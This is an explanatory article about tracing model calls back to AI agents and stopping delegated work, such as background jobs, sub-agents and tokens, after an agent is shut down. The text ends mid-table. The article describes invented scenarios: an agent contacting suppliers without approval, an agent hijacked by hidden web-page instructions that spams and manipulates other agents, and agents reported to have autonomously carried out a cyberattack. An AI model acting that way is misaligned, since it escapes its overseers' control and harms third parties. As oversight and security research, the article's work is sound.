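# Agent identifiers: tracing model calls back to the AI agent that made them, and stopping them when it is shut down

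## What keeps running when an AI agent is shut down

An agent identifier is a unique string that refers to one AI agent, or to one running copy of it. People can attach other information to the string, such as who runs the agent and whom to contact when it misbehaves. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, taking actions such as searching the web, running code or sending email. Agents also send part of their work elsewhere. An agent can pass a long document to a cheaper model for summarising, or start further agents and divide the task among them.

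The company that runs an agent can switch it off, but other organisations often own and run the models that the agent called, and they may not know that it has been shut down. Researchers and standards bodies have therefore proposed attaching identifiers and signed credentials to agents' calls, so that the organisation receiving a call could tell which agent made it. Whether this would let anyone stop the work that the agent started depends on the details of how one program calls another.

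The originating agent is the agent whose decision started the delegated work, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A recruited model is an existing model, either run by someone else or downloaded, that the agent uses for part of its task. A recruited call is a single request to a recruited model. A provider is an organisation that runs a model and answers requests to it.

### How an agent calls another model

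The program around the agent's own model makes each call by sending a web request to the provider's API (application programming interface), the address where the provider's machines accept requests from other programs. The request contains the model's name, the input text and an API key, which is a secret string that the provider issued to a customer. The provider's server uses the key to find the customer's account, runs the model, returns the answer and charges the account.

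An ordinary call carries little else. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, the key goes in a header, a labelled line at the top of the request, and a customer who belongs to several organisations adds headers that select the organisation and project to charge. OpenAI's servers give every request an ID and return it with the answer, so that the customer and support staff can identify the request later. Anthropic's *API overview* describes a similar arrangement, in which the reply carries a request ID, the ID of the organisation that owns the key, and the ID of the workspace, a subdivision that customers use to separate projects and spending.

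These headers let the provider charge the right customer and tell requests apart, but none of them identifies the agent. If a company runs twenty agents under one key, the provider's account records show only one customer. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

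One header could carry the agent's name. OpenAI lets the caller add its own ID to each request, up to 512 characters in any format, and logs the value. But the header is optional, OpenAI's client software does not fill it in, and its main use is to help customers trace requests that went missing in a network failure. OpenAI also asks for a different value for each request, so the agent's name would have to be one part of a longer string. The caller can also type any value, and *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for agent identifiers, points out that any attacker could mimic a string containing an AI system's name.

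The output of the work may also be deleted quickly. OpenAI keeps the output of a long-running job on disk for only about ten minutes if the customer is on "zero data retention" terms, so someone who asks about the job an hour later may find little more than a charge on an account.

### Why the work outlives the agent

Shutting down an agent usually means that the operating system ends its process, which stops the program and frees its memory. This alone does not notify the providers whose models are still working for the agent. At most, it closes a network connection, and the effect of that depends on the type of call and the provider.

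In a synchronous call, the simplest kind, the caller holds the connection open until the answer arrives. OpenAI cancels a synchronous response when the connection closes, but other providers differ. OpenRouter, a service that routes its customers' requests to many providers, lists what happens at each one when the connection breaks during a streamed request, where the answer arrives in pieces as the model writes it. At 24 of the listed providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the model stops generating and billing stops too. At another 24, including Google, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service, the model keeps generating until the answer is complete. If an OpenRouter customer did not ask for streaming, breaking the connection doesn't stop the model at any provider, and the customer pays for the full answer.

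Providers design longer jobs to continue if the connection drops. In OpenAI's background mode, for example, which is meant for tasks that take several minutes, the customer's program submits a job, receives a response ID and checks back periodically. Stopping the job requires a separate cancel request with the response ID. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, this works only for jobs started in background mode. If the agent kept the ID only in its own memory, the ID is lost when the process ends.

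Batches can run even longer. Anthropic accepts batches of requests for later processing at half price, and a batch doesn't expire until 24 hours after it is created. The customer can ask to cancel it, but according to Anthropic's *Cancel a Message Batch*, the system may first finish requests it cannot interrupt, and sometimes the cancellation stops no requests. Background sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also keep running with no terminal attached, according to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*.

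Providers keep work running after a connection drops because connections often fail, and customers do not want to lose an hour of paid work to a weak signal. As a result, when a customer stops communicating, the provider cannot tell whether somebody has shut the agent down or it will reconnect in a minute.

Once the key is withdrawn, new requests under it fail after a delay that OpenAI puts at a few seconds. But a background job that OpenAI accepted a minute earlier has already passed the key check. If the company's other agents use the same key, they lose access too.

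Stopping an agent's work is easier when one provider hosts all of it. Anthropic also hosts whole agent sessions on its own servers, and its *Session event stream* describes how customers can interrupt or redirect a running session by sending it events. According to Anthropic, when several agents share a session, an interrupt that doesn't name a particular thread of work reaches every active thread. Anthropic has the list of threads and the means to stop them, but no such list exists by default when an agent's work is spread across several companies.

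### Naming an agent, proving the name, proving a permission

Proposals to close this gap often conflate three things that an engineer has to build separately: naming an agent, proving that a caller is the agent it claims to be, and proving that the caller is allowed to do what it requests.

Chan and colleagues compare an AI identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which names one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. They propose giving an identifier to each instance, meaning one running copy of an AI system with its own history of interaction, such as a single chat session. For example, a random string could refer to Tuesday afternoon's session with a shopping assistant and to no other session. Each session needs its own identifier because two sessions of the same system can behave quite differently if their users give different instructions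 or an attacker hijacks one of them. Under the same proposal, an instance's ID could also record which other instances created it.

A credential is data that lets its holder prove an identity or a permission, such as an API key. A token is a credential, usually signed and short-lived, that a program sends with a request. (In AI, "token" also means a fragment of text that a model reads or writes.) Anthropic's *Authentication* describes one method in which a program running in a company's cloud exchanges proof of identity from that cloud's login system for a short-lived access token, so the program never has to hold a permanent key. The US standards agency NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse.

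A static API key does not prove identity, as NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) stresses, because any person or program that gets hold of the key can use it. Among the keys Anthropic issues, a personal key acts as a particular employee, with that employee's permissions. A service account key acts as an account that an administrator set up for a shared or automated workload. An older type, the workspace key, is not tied to any person or account. An agent with a workspace key therefore has permissions but no identity, and an agent that borrows an employee's personal key is identified as that employee. NIST warns that lending credentials to agents in this way leaves gaps in accountability.

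An attestation is signed evidence about what software is running, and where. Apple's App Attest service provides one for phone apps. An installed app proves that it is a genuine, unmodified build of an app its developer registered, and Anthropic then issues the device a token that expires after an hour. On servers, a standard called SPIFFE works similarly. An issuing system checks properties of a running process before giving it a certificate. Otsuka and colleagues note that such evidence authenticates the container but not the content. A provider can therefore tell that a trusted process is calling, but not what that process will do next.

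A delegation chain is the ordered record of who handed a task or permission to whom. If Alice asks a scheduling agent to plan a trip, and that agent asks a booking agent to buy the ticket, the chain runs from Alice to the scheduling agent to the booking agent. A token can hold part of this record, for example in a field identifying the agent that is acting on Alice's authority. Each hand-over should narrow what the next agent may do, so that the booking agent cannot end up with powers Alice never granted.

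Revocation means withdrawing a credential before it expires, as when an administrator deletes a leaked API key. It can also follow from another event, as when an employee leaves the organisation and their personal key stops working. In either case, somebody has to know which credentials the agent holds, or which person or account those credentials depend on.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), also treats identification and authentication separately, and places the issuing and revoking of keys under authentication. When an agent is shut down, a provider needs a name to find the right job among millions. It also needs proof that the name is genuine, because a false report could otherwise stop a stranger's work. And it needs to know who has permission to order the stop, because it can no longer ask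 the agent.

### An agent stops at noon with four jobs outstanding

An invented case makes the problem easier to follow. A manufacturing company runs an agent that researches battery suppliers. The agent's own model comes from one provider, and during the morning the agent recruits other models to help. Shortly before noon an engineer notices that the agent has begun contacting suppliers without approval. At noon exactly the engineer ends the process. The agent gets no chance to tidy up and leaves no list of what it had started. Four jobs are still outstanding:

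1. A direct call. At 11:58 the agent sent a bundle of contracts to a model at a second provider, under the company's own API key. Several other agents at the company use the same key.
2. A call through a routing service. At 11:59 the agent sent a pricing question to a relay, a party that receives calls and passes them on to a provider under its own account. The relay pools all its customers under one key.
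3. A long job held by a sub-agent, a further agent that the first one started and gave part of its task. The sub-agent is working through several hundred company filings, and it calls a provider with a token issued at 11:50 and valid for 60 minutes.
4. An open-weights model, one whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The agent rented a server during the morning, copied the model onto it and set it to drafting letters. No provider answers requests for this model. The only outside company involved is the one that rents out the server.

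The word "agent" is ambiguous here. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the agent (a configuration of that model, with its instructions and tools), and the workload (a particular running process). One configuration can run as thousands of workloads at once. The engineer in the example ends one workload, but the company may have others with the same instructions, doing approved work under the same key, that it wants to keep running.

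### The four tests

Suppose that at 12:01 the company tells everyone it can think of that the agent has stopped. For each job, the answers to four questions determine what the recipients can do with that news.

Before anyone can stop a job, they have to find out that it exists and which organisation's machines it is running on. The company may not know which providers to ask, and a provider may have the job but no way to search for it.

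The provider can attribute a job to the agent only if it can tie the job to the instance that the engineer ended, using evidence that an impostor could not easily fake. Tracing the job to the company's account is not enough, because approved agents use that account too.

Halting an agent's job means that the model stops computing and that whatever is driving it sends no further requests. Discarding the model's answer is not enough. A provider could halt the job without tracing any calls to the agent if it suspended the company's whole account, but that would stop everyone else's jobs too. The company might hesitate to ask for that because of one runaway research task.

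A cancel request that returns without an error is weak evidence that the work has stopped. In July 2025, a developer reported on a Microsoft forum that a background job cancelled within a second of its start first showed the status "cancelled", but a few minutes later the same query returned "completed" along with the full output (Jha, 2025). This is one user's report about one older model, and it doesn't show how often this happens. It does show why checking the displayed status isn't enough to confirm whether a job has stopped.

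## The case for giving every running AI system an ID

When a provider learns that an agent has stopped, it needs an identifier to find that agent's calls. The customer's account is too broad, and a request ID is too narrow because it refers to a single call. *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, instead proposes giving each running instance its own ID, which the instance sends to the services it uses.

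Earlier that year, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had described a problem that makes such a label attractive. An agent can call copies of itself through an API, or train or program another agent. Stopping it may then mean stopping those sub-agents too, and nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created one. The paper briefly discussed identifiers as one of three ways to keep track of agents, alongside live monitoring and activity logs, and the later paper developed a design for identifiers.

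### What the ID contains

The ID contains an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the part before the colon, and the part after it is unique to each instance. The battery-research agent from the example might be `supplier-research-3:8f41c2`, and a second copy with the same instructions might be `supplier-research-3:b70e95`. The system identifier changes if the developers switch the underlying model, so ChatGPT running on GPT-4 would have a different one from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. If somebody fine-tuned a system, meaning they trained it further on their own data, the new version would get a new system identifier with a link to the original.

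An attribute is any information that might matter to someone dealing with the instance, such as past incidents, test results, the instructions it is following or its relationship to other instances. The ID can hold an attribute or link to it, and some recipients might see more than others. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest three attributes: a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

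When one instance creates another, the creator is the ancestor and the new instance is its descendant. Suppose a user tells an instance to run an influence campaign, and it creates many others to target a different person each. An investigator who catches one of them could follow its ancestor link to the instance that started the campaign. Following the links in the other direction would give a list of that instance's descendants, the kind of list the engineer at the battery company lacks.

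Deployers, the organisations that run AI systems for users, are responsible for issuing IDs. They can easily generate one when a user starts a new chat. If the user reopens a saved chat, it should keep its old ID, because earlier incidents still help explain how the instance behaves. If the user regenerates an answer and then continues from both versions, each branch should have its own ID and a link to their common ancestor.

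Users can get around these rules by copying an old conversation into a new chat, which breaks the link between the two. The deployer could look for similarities between the inputs to one user's instances, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and suggest it, if at all, only where the stakes are high.

### Why a provider should believe an ID

Chan and colleagues list four conditions for trusting an ID: it must arrive exactly as its author created it, the author it names must have created it, it must belong to the instance that presents it, and the recipient must trust the author. They also describe three attacks and argue that existing technology could help defend against each.

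In tampering, an attacker changes the ID on its way to the recipient, perhaps so that complaints are made about someone else's agent. TLS, the encryption used by secure websites, protects against this, and API traffic normally uses it already.

In ID spoofing, an attacker makes up an ID and claims that a reputable company issued it. To prevent this, the real issuer signs its IDs with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a trusted third party vouches that the public key belongs to the issuer. Browsers verify a website's identity in much the same way.

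Instance spoofing, in which an attacker attaches a genuine ID with a valid signature to a different agent, is harder to prevent. ORCID numbers, which each identify one academic researcher, have a similar weakness because there is no reliable way to check somebody's claim that a number is theirs. The proposed defence is to bind the ID cryptographically to each output of the instance. C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other content come from, does this by attaching a signed statement to a specific piece of content. An agent's request could include a similar statement, and in a long exchange each statement could link to the one before.

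This binding helps with shutdown even when an attacker takes over an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads. The agent's requests still come from the same instance and carry the correct ID, so a provider can find that instance. The binding fails if the attacker also gets the signing key, because they can then sign requests from any machine.

The paper leaves aside whether a recipient should trust the author, and it treats accuracy as a separate problem. A correctly signed ID can still contain mistakes. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from the first release. A list of descendants could go out of date in the same way while its signature remained valid. Chan and colleagues also warn that an attacker's agent could commit crimes under a stolen ID, so investigators should probably not treat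 an ID as conclusive evidence.

### One faulty agent, several complaints

In one of the paper's scenarios, a user has an agent that recommends films and things to buy. The agent runs continually and gives its ID to every service it deals with, including search engines and discussion forums. Then it starts to malfunction, either by chance or because of hidden instructions in something it has read. Without the user noticing, it spams the forums, overloads some services with malformed requests and tries to manipulate other agents.

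The services do notice, and each one blocks the agent and uses the information in the ID to notify the deployer. The deployer receives several reports with the same ID, investigates that instance, and may shut it down and tell the user.

Without IDs, a service can revoke the agent's API token and perhaps block its IP address, the network address its requests come from. Chan and colleagues accept that this would keep the agent out of that service. But the agent could still use services it hasn't tried yet, and a token from one service can't identify it at another. A forum and a search engine may complain to the deployer about the same agent without knowing it, and the deployer may not be able to tell which instance they mean.

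*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about OAuth tokens, which let a program use somebody's account at a particular service. These tokens cannot link an agent's activity across services, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them. IP addresses don't reliably identify an agent either, because they can change and several internet users can share one.

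A service could instead warn the user, who could switch the agent off. That may be enough for an attentive user with one agent, but it works less well for someone with many running in the background. The 2024 paper presents IDs as a backup for such cases. The paper also acknowledges that a deployer might ignore the reports, and that the disruption might not be very serious.

The scenario shows how an ID can help a deployer stop an agent it hosts itself, but it doesn't cover work the agent has sent elsewhere.

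### Scam calls from sub-agents at different companies

In another scenario, a user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly at different deployers, to place the calls through a telephone service. Each sub-agent gives the service an ID that names its deployer and links to the original agent. The service stores the ID in its record of each call.

Some victims complain to the telephone company, which goes to the police. The police find the IDs in the call records and contact the sub-agents' deployers, with a warrant for their logs if necessary. They then follow the ancestor links to the original agent and its user.

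If the telephone company had recorded IP addresses, the police could also trace those by asking the internet providers who was using each one. This could take more time and effort, and perhaps another warrant. Chan and colleagues say that IDs could save investigators time, but would not necessarily make an otherwise impossible investigation possible. A scammer could avoid IDs by choosing deployers that don't issue them, or by running the agents without a deployer. The telephone company could respond by refusing to connect an agent that has no ID.

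The scenario assumes that instances at different companies are linked, but the paper does not explain how the link is made. Its rules for assigning and linking IDs cover events that one deployer can observe in its own systems, such as a reopened chat or a second branch of a conversation. When an agent at one company starts an instance at another, the second company can record the ancestor only if the request includes the agent's ID. The paper says that an AI system should send its ID when it queries a service. This would create the link if model providers count as services and store the ID they receive as the ancestor of the instance they start. Competing companies would need to agree on both points.

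The police in this story also have plenty of time, perhaps weeks, to trace a sub-agent back to its creator. An engineer who has just stopped an agent has to work in the opposite direction, from the creator to everything below it, within minutes.

### Who would insist on IDs

A scammer has little reason to give an AI system an ID voluntarily. Chan and colleagues expect the pressure to come from the organizations that AI systems deal with. Services could limit how many requests they accept from AI systems without IDs. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID when an AI system moves a large sum. Large companies could refuse to deal with unidentified agents. HTTPS, which secures connections to websites, became the norm without central enforcement, partly because search engines promoted it and browsers warned people about sites that lacked it.

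However, the proposal recommends only limited experiments, mainly where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people, and it would still let instances without IDs use services. Its reasons for this caution include the burden of implementation and the risks to privacy.

These priorities leave a gap for delegated work. Asking a model to read a bundle of contracts neither moves money nor contacts anyone, so a provider following these priorities would have little reason to ask for an ID with the request. The provider could still give its own instance an ID without the customer's help. But that ID would lack the ancestor link, so the company could not find the job by naming the agent it had stopped. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them.

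### IDs for finding someone responsible

In several later proposals, the main purpose of agent IDs is accountability. In August 2026, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) argued for them in the online publication AI Frontiers, after OpenAI agents had autonomously carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was eventually traced to OpenAI, but they warn that a future attacker might hide the evidence, or that an AI with no human principal might run itself on poorly monitored machines, leaving the victims with no one to pursue.

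The design came out of a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI laboratories, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. Each agent would register with an independent registry, which would link it to a responsible person or company and give it a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier means little on its own, but other parties could ask the registry to trace it. A separate profile would list the models the agent uses, what it may do and who authorised it. A business could ignore the identifier and profile in a trivial exchange, but ask for the principal's name before a large transfer.

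Hadfield and colleagues also want the system to track an agent's genealogy and authorisations, because agents can split, multiply or merge, and may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. This resembles the ancestor and descendant links in the 2024 design, but the purpose is to connect harm to a legal person. The ID proposal includes no signal for stopping an agent's delegated work. The closest measure is a suggestion, in a separate discussion of payments, for procedures to freeze accounts associated with rogue agents.

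Their privacy protection could even slow a shutdown. They call the identifiers "pairwise", a term from web login standards, where each recipient gets a different identifier for the same user so that recipients cannot match their records. If agent registries did the same, a forum and a search engine with complaints about the same agent would see two different identifiers, and would need the registry to tell them that both belonged to that agent.

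Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, made a similar call on 10 August 2026, when he told a defence intelligence conference that success with AI agents had to start with a common identity system. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) describes the requirement as a digital birth certificate for people, devices and agents. Under the "zero trust" approach to security, users and devices repeatedly prove who they are and get as little access as possible, but an agent may need broad access to work on its own. Cossa said the US government had no unified identity system for agents across its agencies, and planned to begin pilots that autumn. The identity would determine what an agent may access. An administrator could presumably withdraw that access, but the plan as reported has no mechanism for stopping work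 already under way.

China's market regulator released a national standard for connecting AI agents in June 2026. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the standard includes identity codes and a unified system for managing agents' identities. The standard's stated aims are to secure interaction between agents in different domains and to lower development costs.

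Estonia announced "AI ID codes" in the same month. According to the Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), the codes would let AI act for people, companies and organisations within defined limits, in a way that others could verify and audit. By October the plan had been reduced to one registered agent per individual, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The code would show whom an agent acts for, but the responsible minister said it would not give the agent an identity of its own. Such a code would not by itself distinguish one of the agent's sessions from another. The IT company Cybernetica, which helped build Estonia's digital government, objected that registration alone would not make an agent secure, and said agents would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to a national ID card.

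### IDs as a way to intervene

Other proposals use IDs to help stop agents. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, describes a regulator who receives reports of an agent running financial scams. The regulator matches the identifier on the transactions to a file about the agent and asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. The ID leads the regulator to the company that can stop the agent, but it doesn't make the company act. In a summary with the same title, Chan notes that information is not enough to reduce risk, because somebody also needs an effective process for acting on it, and delays could be harmful.

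*Infrastructure for AI Agents* treats identification and intervention as separate pieces of engineering. Chan and colleagues compare an agent ID to the process ID that an operating system assigns to each running program, which lets an administrator monitor or restrict one program without affecting the others. Their tools for intervening include an "oversight layer", which monitors an agent and lets someone reject its actions, and an "agent channel", a separate entrance for agents' traffic that a service could close in an emergency without shutting out its human users. The ID would help people apply such tools to the right agent. The paper leaves open what someone who has an agent's ID should be allowed to do with it, including whether they may contact the agent.

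Traceable identity is also one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents that came out of an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. It calls for unique, verifiable identifiers, together with credentials that have a defined scope and a time limit and that the agent cannot transfer. It divides the work among four kinds of organisation:

- Model developers supply verifiable information about where a model came from and what it can do. They also signal changes, such as fine-tuning, after which an agent's credentials need checking again.
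- Agent developers build the systems that issue credentials, and let each agent prove who authorised it and for what.
- Deployers set identity policies that suit the agent's work, and manage its credentials from issue to expiry.
- Cloud platforms tie credentials to a trusted computing environment, so that stolen credentials don't work elsewhere.

Organisations also need a policy for agents that keep running after the user session that authorised them ends. The agents' credentials might expire, pass to somebody else or require fresh authorisation.

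The principle lists three purposes of identity: checking who is calling, attributing actions afterwards, and intervening. Yet none of the duties requires one organisation to accept a stop order from another. A separate principle, interruptibility, calls for kill switches that the agent cannot control, at the level of the task, the session and the whole system.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal from November, connects identity to stopping most directly. Under it, when a principal revokes an agent's authority, every credential derived from that authority becomes invalid, including those of sub-agents along the delegation chain. This depends at most partly on the agent's cooperation, since a sub-agent with an invalid credential could not make another authorised call. But jobs that a provider had already accepted would need a separate instruction to stop, as they do when an API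 key is withdrawn.

### The contracts at the second provider

Job 1 of the example was a direct call to a second provider at 11:58. Suppose the company had given the battery agent a signed ID and the request included it. The provider checks the signature, stores the ID next to the job and starts an instance of its own model to read the contracts. That instance also gets an ID, which lists the battery agent as its ancestor.

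At 12:01 the company sends the provider the ID of the agent it has stopped. The provider searches for the ID, finds the contracts job and leaves the company's other jobs alone.

The company still has to know which provider to contact. A descendant link would help if the second provider had sent back its new instance's ID at 11:58, so that the agent's record listed it. The 2024 design has no procedure for sending IDs back between companies. The record would also have to remain available after the agent stops, and Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should remain accessible after that point. If there is no record, the company can notify every provider where it has an account, and each can search for the ID.

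How reliably the provider can attribute the job depends on how the company manages its signing keys. If the company's agents all share one signing key, as they now share an API key, any of them could sign a request in the stopped agent's name. The provider would then know only that the request came from the company. Giving each instance its own signing key would solve this, provided no other agent could access that key.

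To halt the job, the company has to tell the provider to stop the model, and the ID design has no message for this. With the faulty recommendation agent, the services reported to a deployer, which stopped the agent on its own machines. Here the company has already stopped its agent, but the model is running on the provider's machines. The company could sign the stop order with the key it used to sign the agent's ID, to show that both came from the same source. The provider would still need a rule that such an order is sufficient, a way to interrupt the job, and a way to report that the model had stopped.

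## The case for extending existing login and permission standards

Companies already use identity systems to identify the programs on their servers and control what each one may do. Several groups of engineers argue that an agent is just another program, so it should use these systems too instead of a new kind of ID.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) makes this case in detail. Its six authors, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI, wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. They define an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and uses tools until the model or the agent's own logic ends the task. They object that developers keep designing agent identity schemes in isolation, often without knowing about older tools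 that do the same job. The draft therefore explains how to combine existing standards, chiefly SPIFFE for identifying software and OAuth for permissions, into an "agent identity management system" (AIMS), without adding a new protocol.

The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft in 2026. The group is now developing it, but it is not yet a standard.

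NIST took a similar position in August 2026, arguing that login systems have had most of the identity problems seen with agents for decades. It says each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it, and thinks SPIFFE and OAuth can already provide much of this inside a company. In October it published a post on design principles, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NIST expects more difficulty with consumers' agents, because an online shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent. If the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

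### An identifier and a key for every agent

Under AIMS, every agent has exactly one WIMSE identifier, which looks like a web address and is unique within one organisation's identity system. The battery-research agent's identifier might be `spiffe://manufacturer.example/agents/supplier-research`. It stays the same as long as the workload identity exists, because permission checks and audit records depend on it.

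The agent also needs a way to prove that the identifier belongs to it:

1. When the agent starts, an issuing system collects evidence about it, such as which software is running, on which machine, and what started it. A company might require several kinds of evidence for a risky agent.
2. If the evidence satisfies the company's rules, the issuing system signs a short-lived credential that links the identifier to a public key. The agent's program has the matching private key.
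3. The program uses the private key to prove its identity whenever it calls another service.
4. Before the credential expires, the issuing system checks the agent again and gives it a new one.

The language model itself must never have access to the credentials. If it did, an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that trick the model into revealing the credentials.

The private key matters because most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares them to cash, which a thief can spend as easily as the owner. A credential bound to a key is useless to a thief who doesn't also have the key.

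An API key is a bearer credential too, and Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Such a key doesn't prove who is using it, tends to last a long time, and is hard to replace. Their draft still permits one kind of bearer credential from SPIFFE, but it must expire, and they recommend a short lifetime.

One way an agent can prove that it has the private key is mutual TLS, in which both programs show certificates when they open an encrypted connection. This works well unless the traffic passes through a gateway or load balancer that ends one connection and opens another, because the service then receives the gateway's identity instead of the agent's.

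The other way is to sign each request. Under the WIMSE rules for signed web requests, the signature covers the request type, the path, a digest of the content and the agent's identity token. A digest is a short value computed from the content, and it changes if anyone alters the content. The service can therefore check who signed the request and whether its content is intact, even after the request has passed through several machines.

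A signature doesn't stop someone from copying a signed request and sending it again. Services can limit this by accepting each request only for a short time, requiring it to name its intended recipient, and rejecting any request ID they have already seen.

AIMS covers calls to models as well as tools, because the draft includes the language model among the services that authenticate an agent. In the noon example, the battery agent could sign the bundle of contracts with its own key. That signature would give the second provider much of what a signed ID from Chan and colleagues' design would, using standards that many companies already use.

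### How a token can list everyone in the chain

A signed request identifies the program that sent it, which may not be the agent that started the work. In job 3 of the example, only a sub-agent contacts the provider, so the provider needs a record of the hand-over to trace the call back to the battery agent.

OAuth has had a place for such a record since January 2020, when the IETF published a standard called Token Exchange. An OAuth token comes from an authorization server, which decides what a program may do and signs a token to that effect. The token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of labelled values known as claims. For job 3, the exchange could work like this:

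1. Priya, an employee, asks the battery agent to research suppliers and approves its access. The company's authorization server gives the agent a token with Priya as the user.
2. The agent starts a sub-agent to read company filings.
3. The sub-agent presents the agent's token to the authorization server and proves its own identity.
4. The server issues a new token, which lists both agents and works only at the model provider.
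5. The sub-agent sends this token to the provider with each request.

The new token might contain the following claims, with the times simplified:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "priya",
  "aud": "https://api.provider.example",
  "scope": "summarise_filings",
  "iat": "11:50",
  "exp": "12:50",
  "act": {
    "sub": "filings-reader",
    "act": {
      "sub": "supplier-research"
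    }
  }
}
```

The first three claims identify the issuer, the user and the intended recipient (the "audience"). `scope` is what the token permits, and `iat` and `exp` are when it was issued and when it expires. `act`, short for "actor", identifies the program using the token, here the sub-agent. It contains a second `act` claim identifying the previous actor, the battery agent. If the sub-agent started another agent, the next token would have three nested `act` claims.

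A provider that receives this token can therefore find the originating agent in the innermost `act` claim. But under the Token Exchange standard, a recipient uses only the outermost actor when deciding whether to allow a request. The inner layers do not limit what the sub-agent may do, and *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) describes them as history for audit.

The nested claims in an exchanged token can record the original chain, so Prakash (2026) goes too far in *AIP* by saying that token exchange produces a new token with no such record. But Prakash is right that the holder of an ordinary OAuth token cannot narrow the token's permissions without going back to the server.

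The example also assumes that the provider accepts tokens from the manufacturer's server. If the provider has its own authorization server, Kasselman and colleagues recommend an extra step in which the manufacturer's server issues a signed grant and the sub-agent exchanges it for a token from the provider's server. Each server can add, change or remove claims. The IETF draft for these exchanges doesn't define a format for the claims passed between servers, so the battery agent's name reaches the provider only if both companies have arranged to preserve it.

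### Adding limits and signatures at each hop

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, propose a fuller record to go with the `act` claim. They point out that nested `act` claims list who took part but omit the limits that applied at each step. They also point out that the authorization server writes the whole list itself, with no proof that any of the agents agreed to a hand-over.

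Their `delegation_chain` claim is a list with one record for each hop, the most recent first. Each record contains the time of the delegation and the identifiers of the agents that delegated and received the work. It can also include the permissions handed over, a more detailed policy and a plain description of the task. In one example, agent A lets agent B check the inventory for item 123 and do nothing else. Each hop can keep or reduce the permissions but cannot add to them.

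The authorization server signs every record, and the delegating agent should sign it too, with the private key linked to its identifier. That way, a compromised server can't invent a hand-over on its own, and the agent can't later deny one it signed. The server may also ask the user to approve a hand-over, for example if the agent is delegating to a new agent or to another company.

For job 3, the second signature would give the provider evidence from the battery agent itself that it had started the sub-agent. If the manufacturer later asked the provider to stop the agent's work, the provider would not have to rely only on the server's record of who had delegated what. The agent's signature is optional, so a company that trusts its authorization server completely can leave it out. If the provider can't find a trusted public key for the agent, it must treat the signature as unverifiable.

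This first version handles only chains in a straight line. If two agents gave work to the same sub-agent, their chains would meet, and Liu and colleagues leave such cases to later extensions. Shared sub-agents also complicate shutdown, because one parent may stop while the other still needs the work.

### Narrowing a token without asking the server

Contacting a server at every hop takes time, and no one can delegate if the server is down. Other designs let whoever holds a token narrow its permissions and pass it on without contacting the server.

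Macaroons, which date from 2014, do this with a keyed hash (HMAC). An HMAC takes a secret key and a piece of text and produces a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes a first code, s₀ = HMAC(K, token ID). To add a restriction such as "filings only", a holder uses the old code as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "filings only")

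The holder passes on the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The next holder can compute s₂ by adding another restriction, but cannot work backwards from s₁ to s₀ to remove the first one. A service checks the token by repeating the calculation from K, so it needs K, which would also let it create any token. Macaroons suit a group of services that trust each other, but a manufacturer would not want to give its secret key to every model provider.

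Biscuits are similar tokens that use public-key signatures. Each restriction goes into a new signed block at the end of the token. A service can check all the blocks with the issuer's public key, which can't be used to create new tokens. The restrictions are written in a small logic language, so a condition can combine several facts.

Asor offers a third version, built from ordinary OAuth tokens. Each new token contains a hash of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a different parent with wider permissions. The service receives the whole chain and checks that each token expires no later than its parent and that its permissions are a subset of its parent's. If a parent token lets an agent read at most 5,000 rows, a child token could lower the limit to 500. A child with no limit would fail the check because it would allow unlimited access.

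These methods differ in how much they reveal about the originating agent and in whether anyone has a list of its sub-agents:

| Method | What the provider can learn about the originating agent | Who has a record of every hand-over |
|---|---|---|
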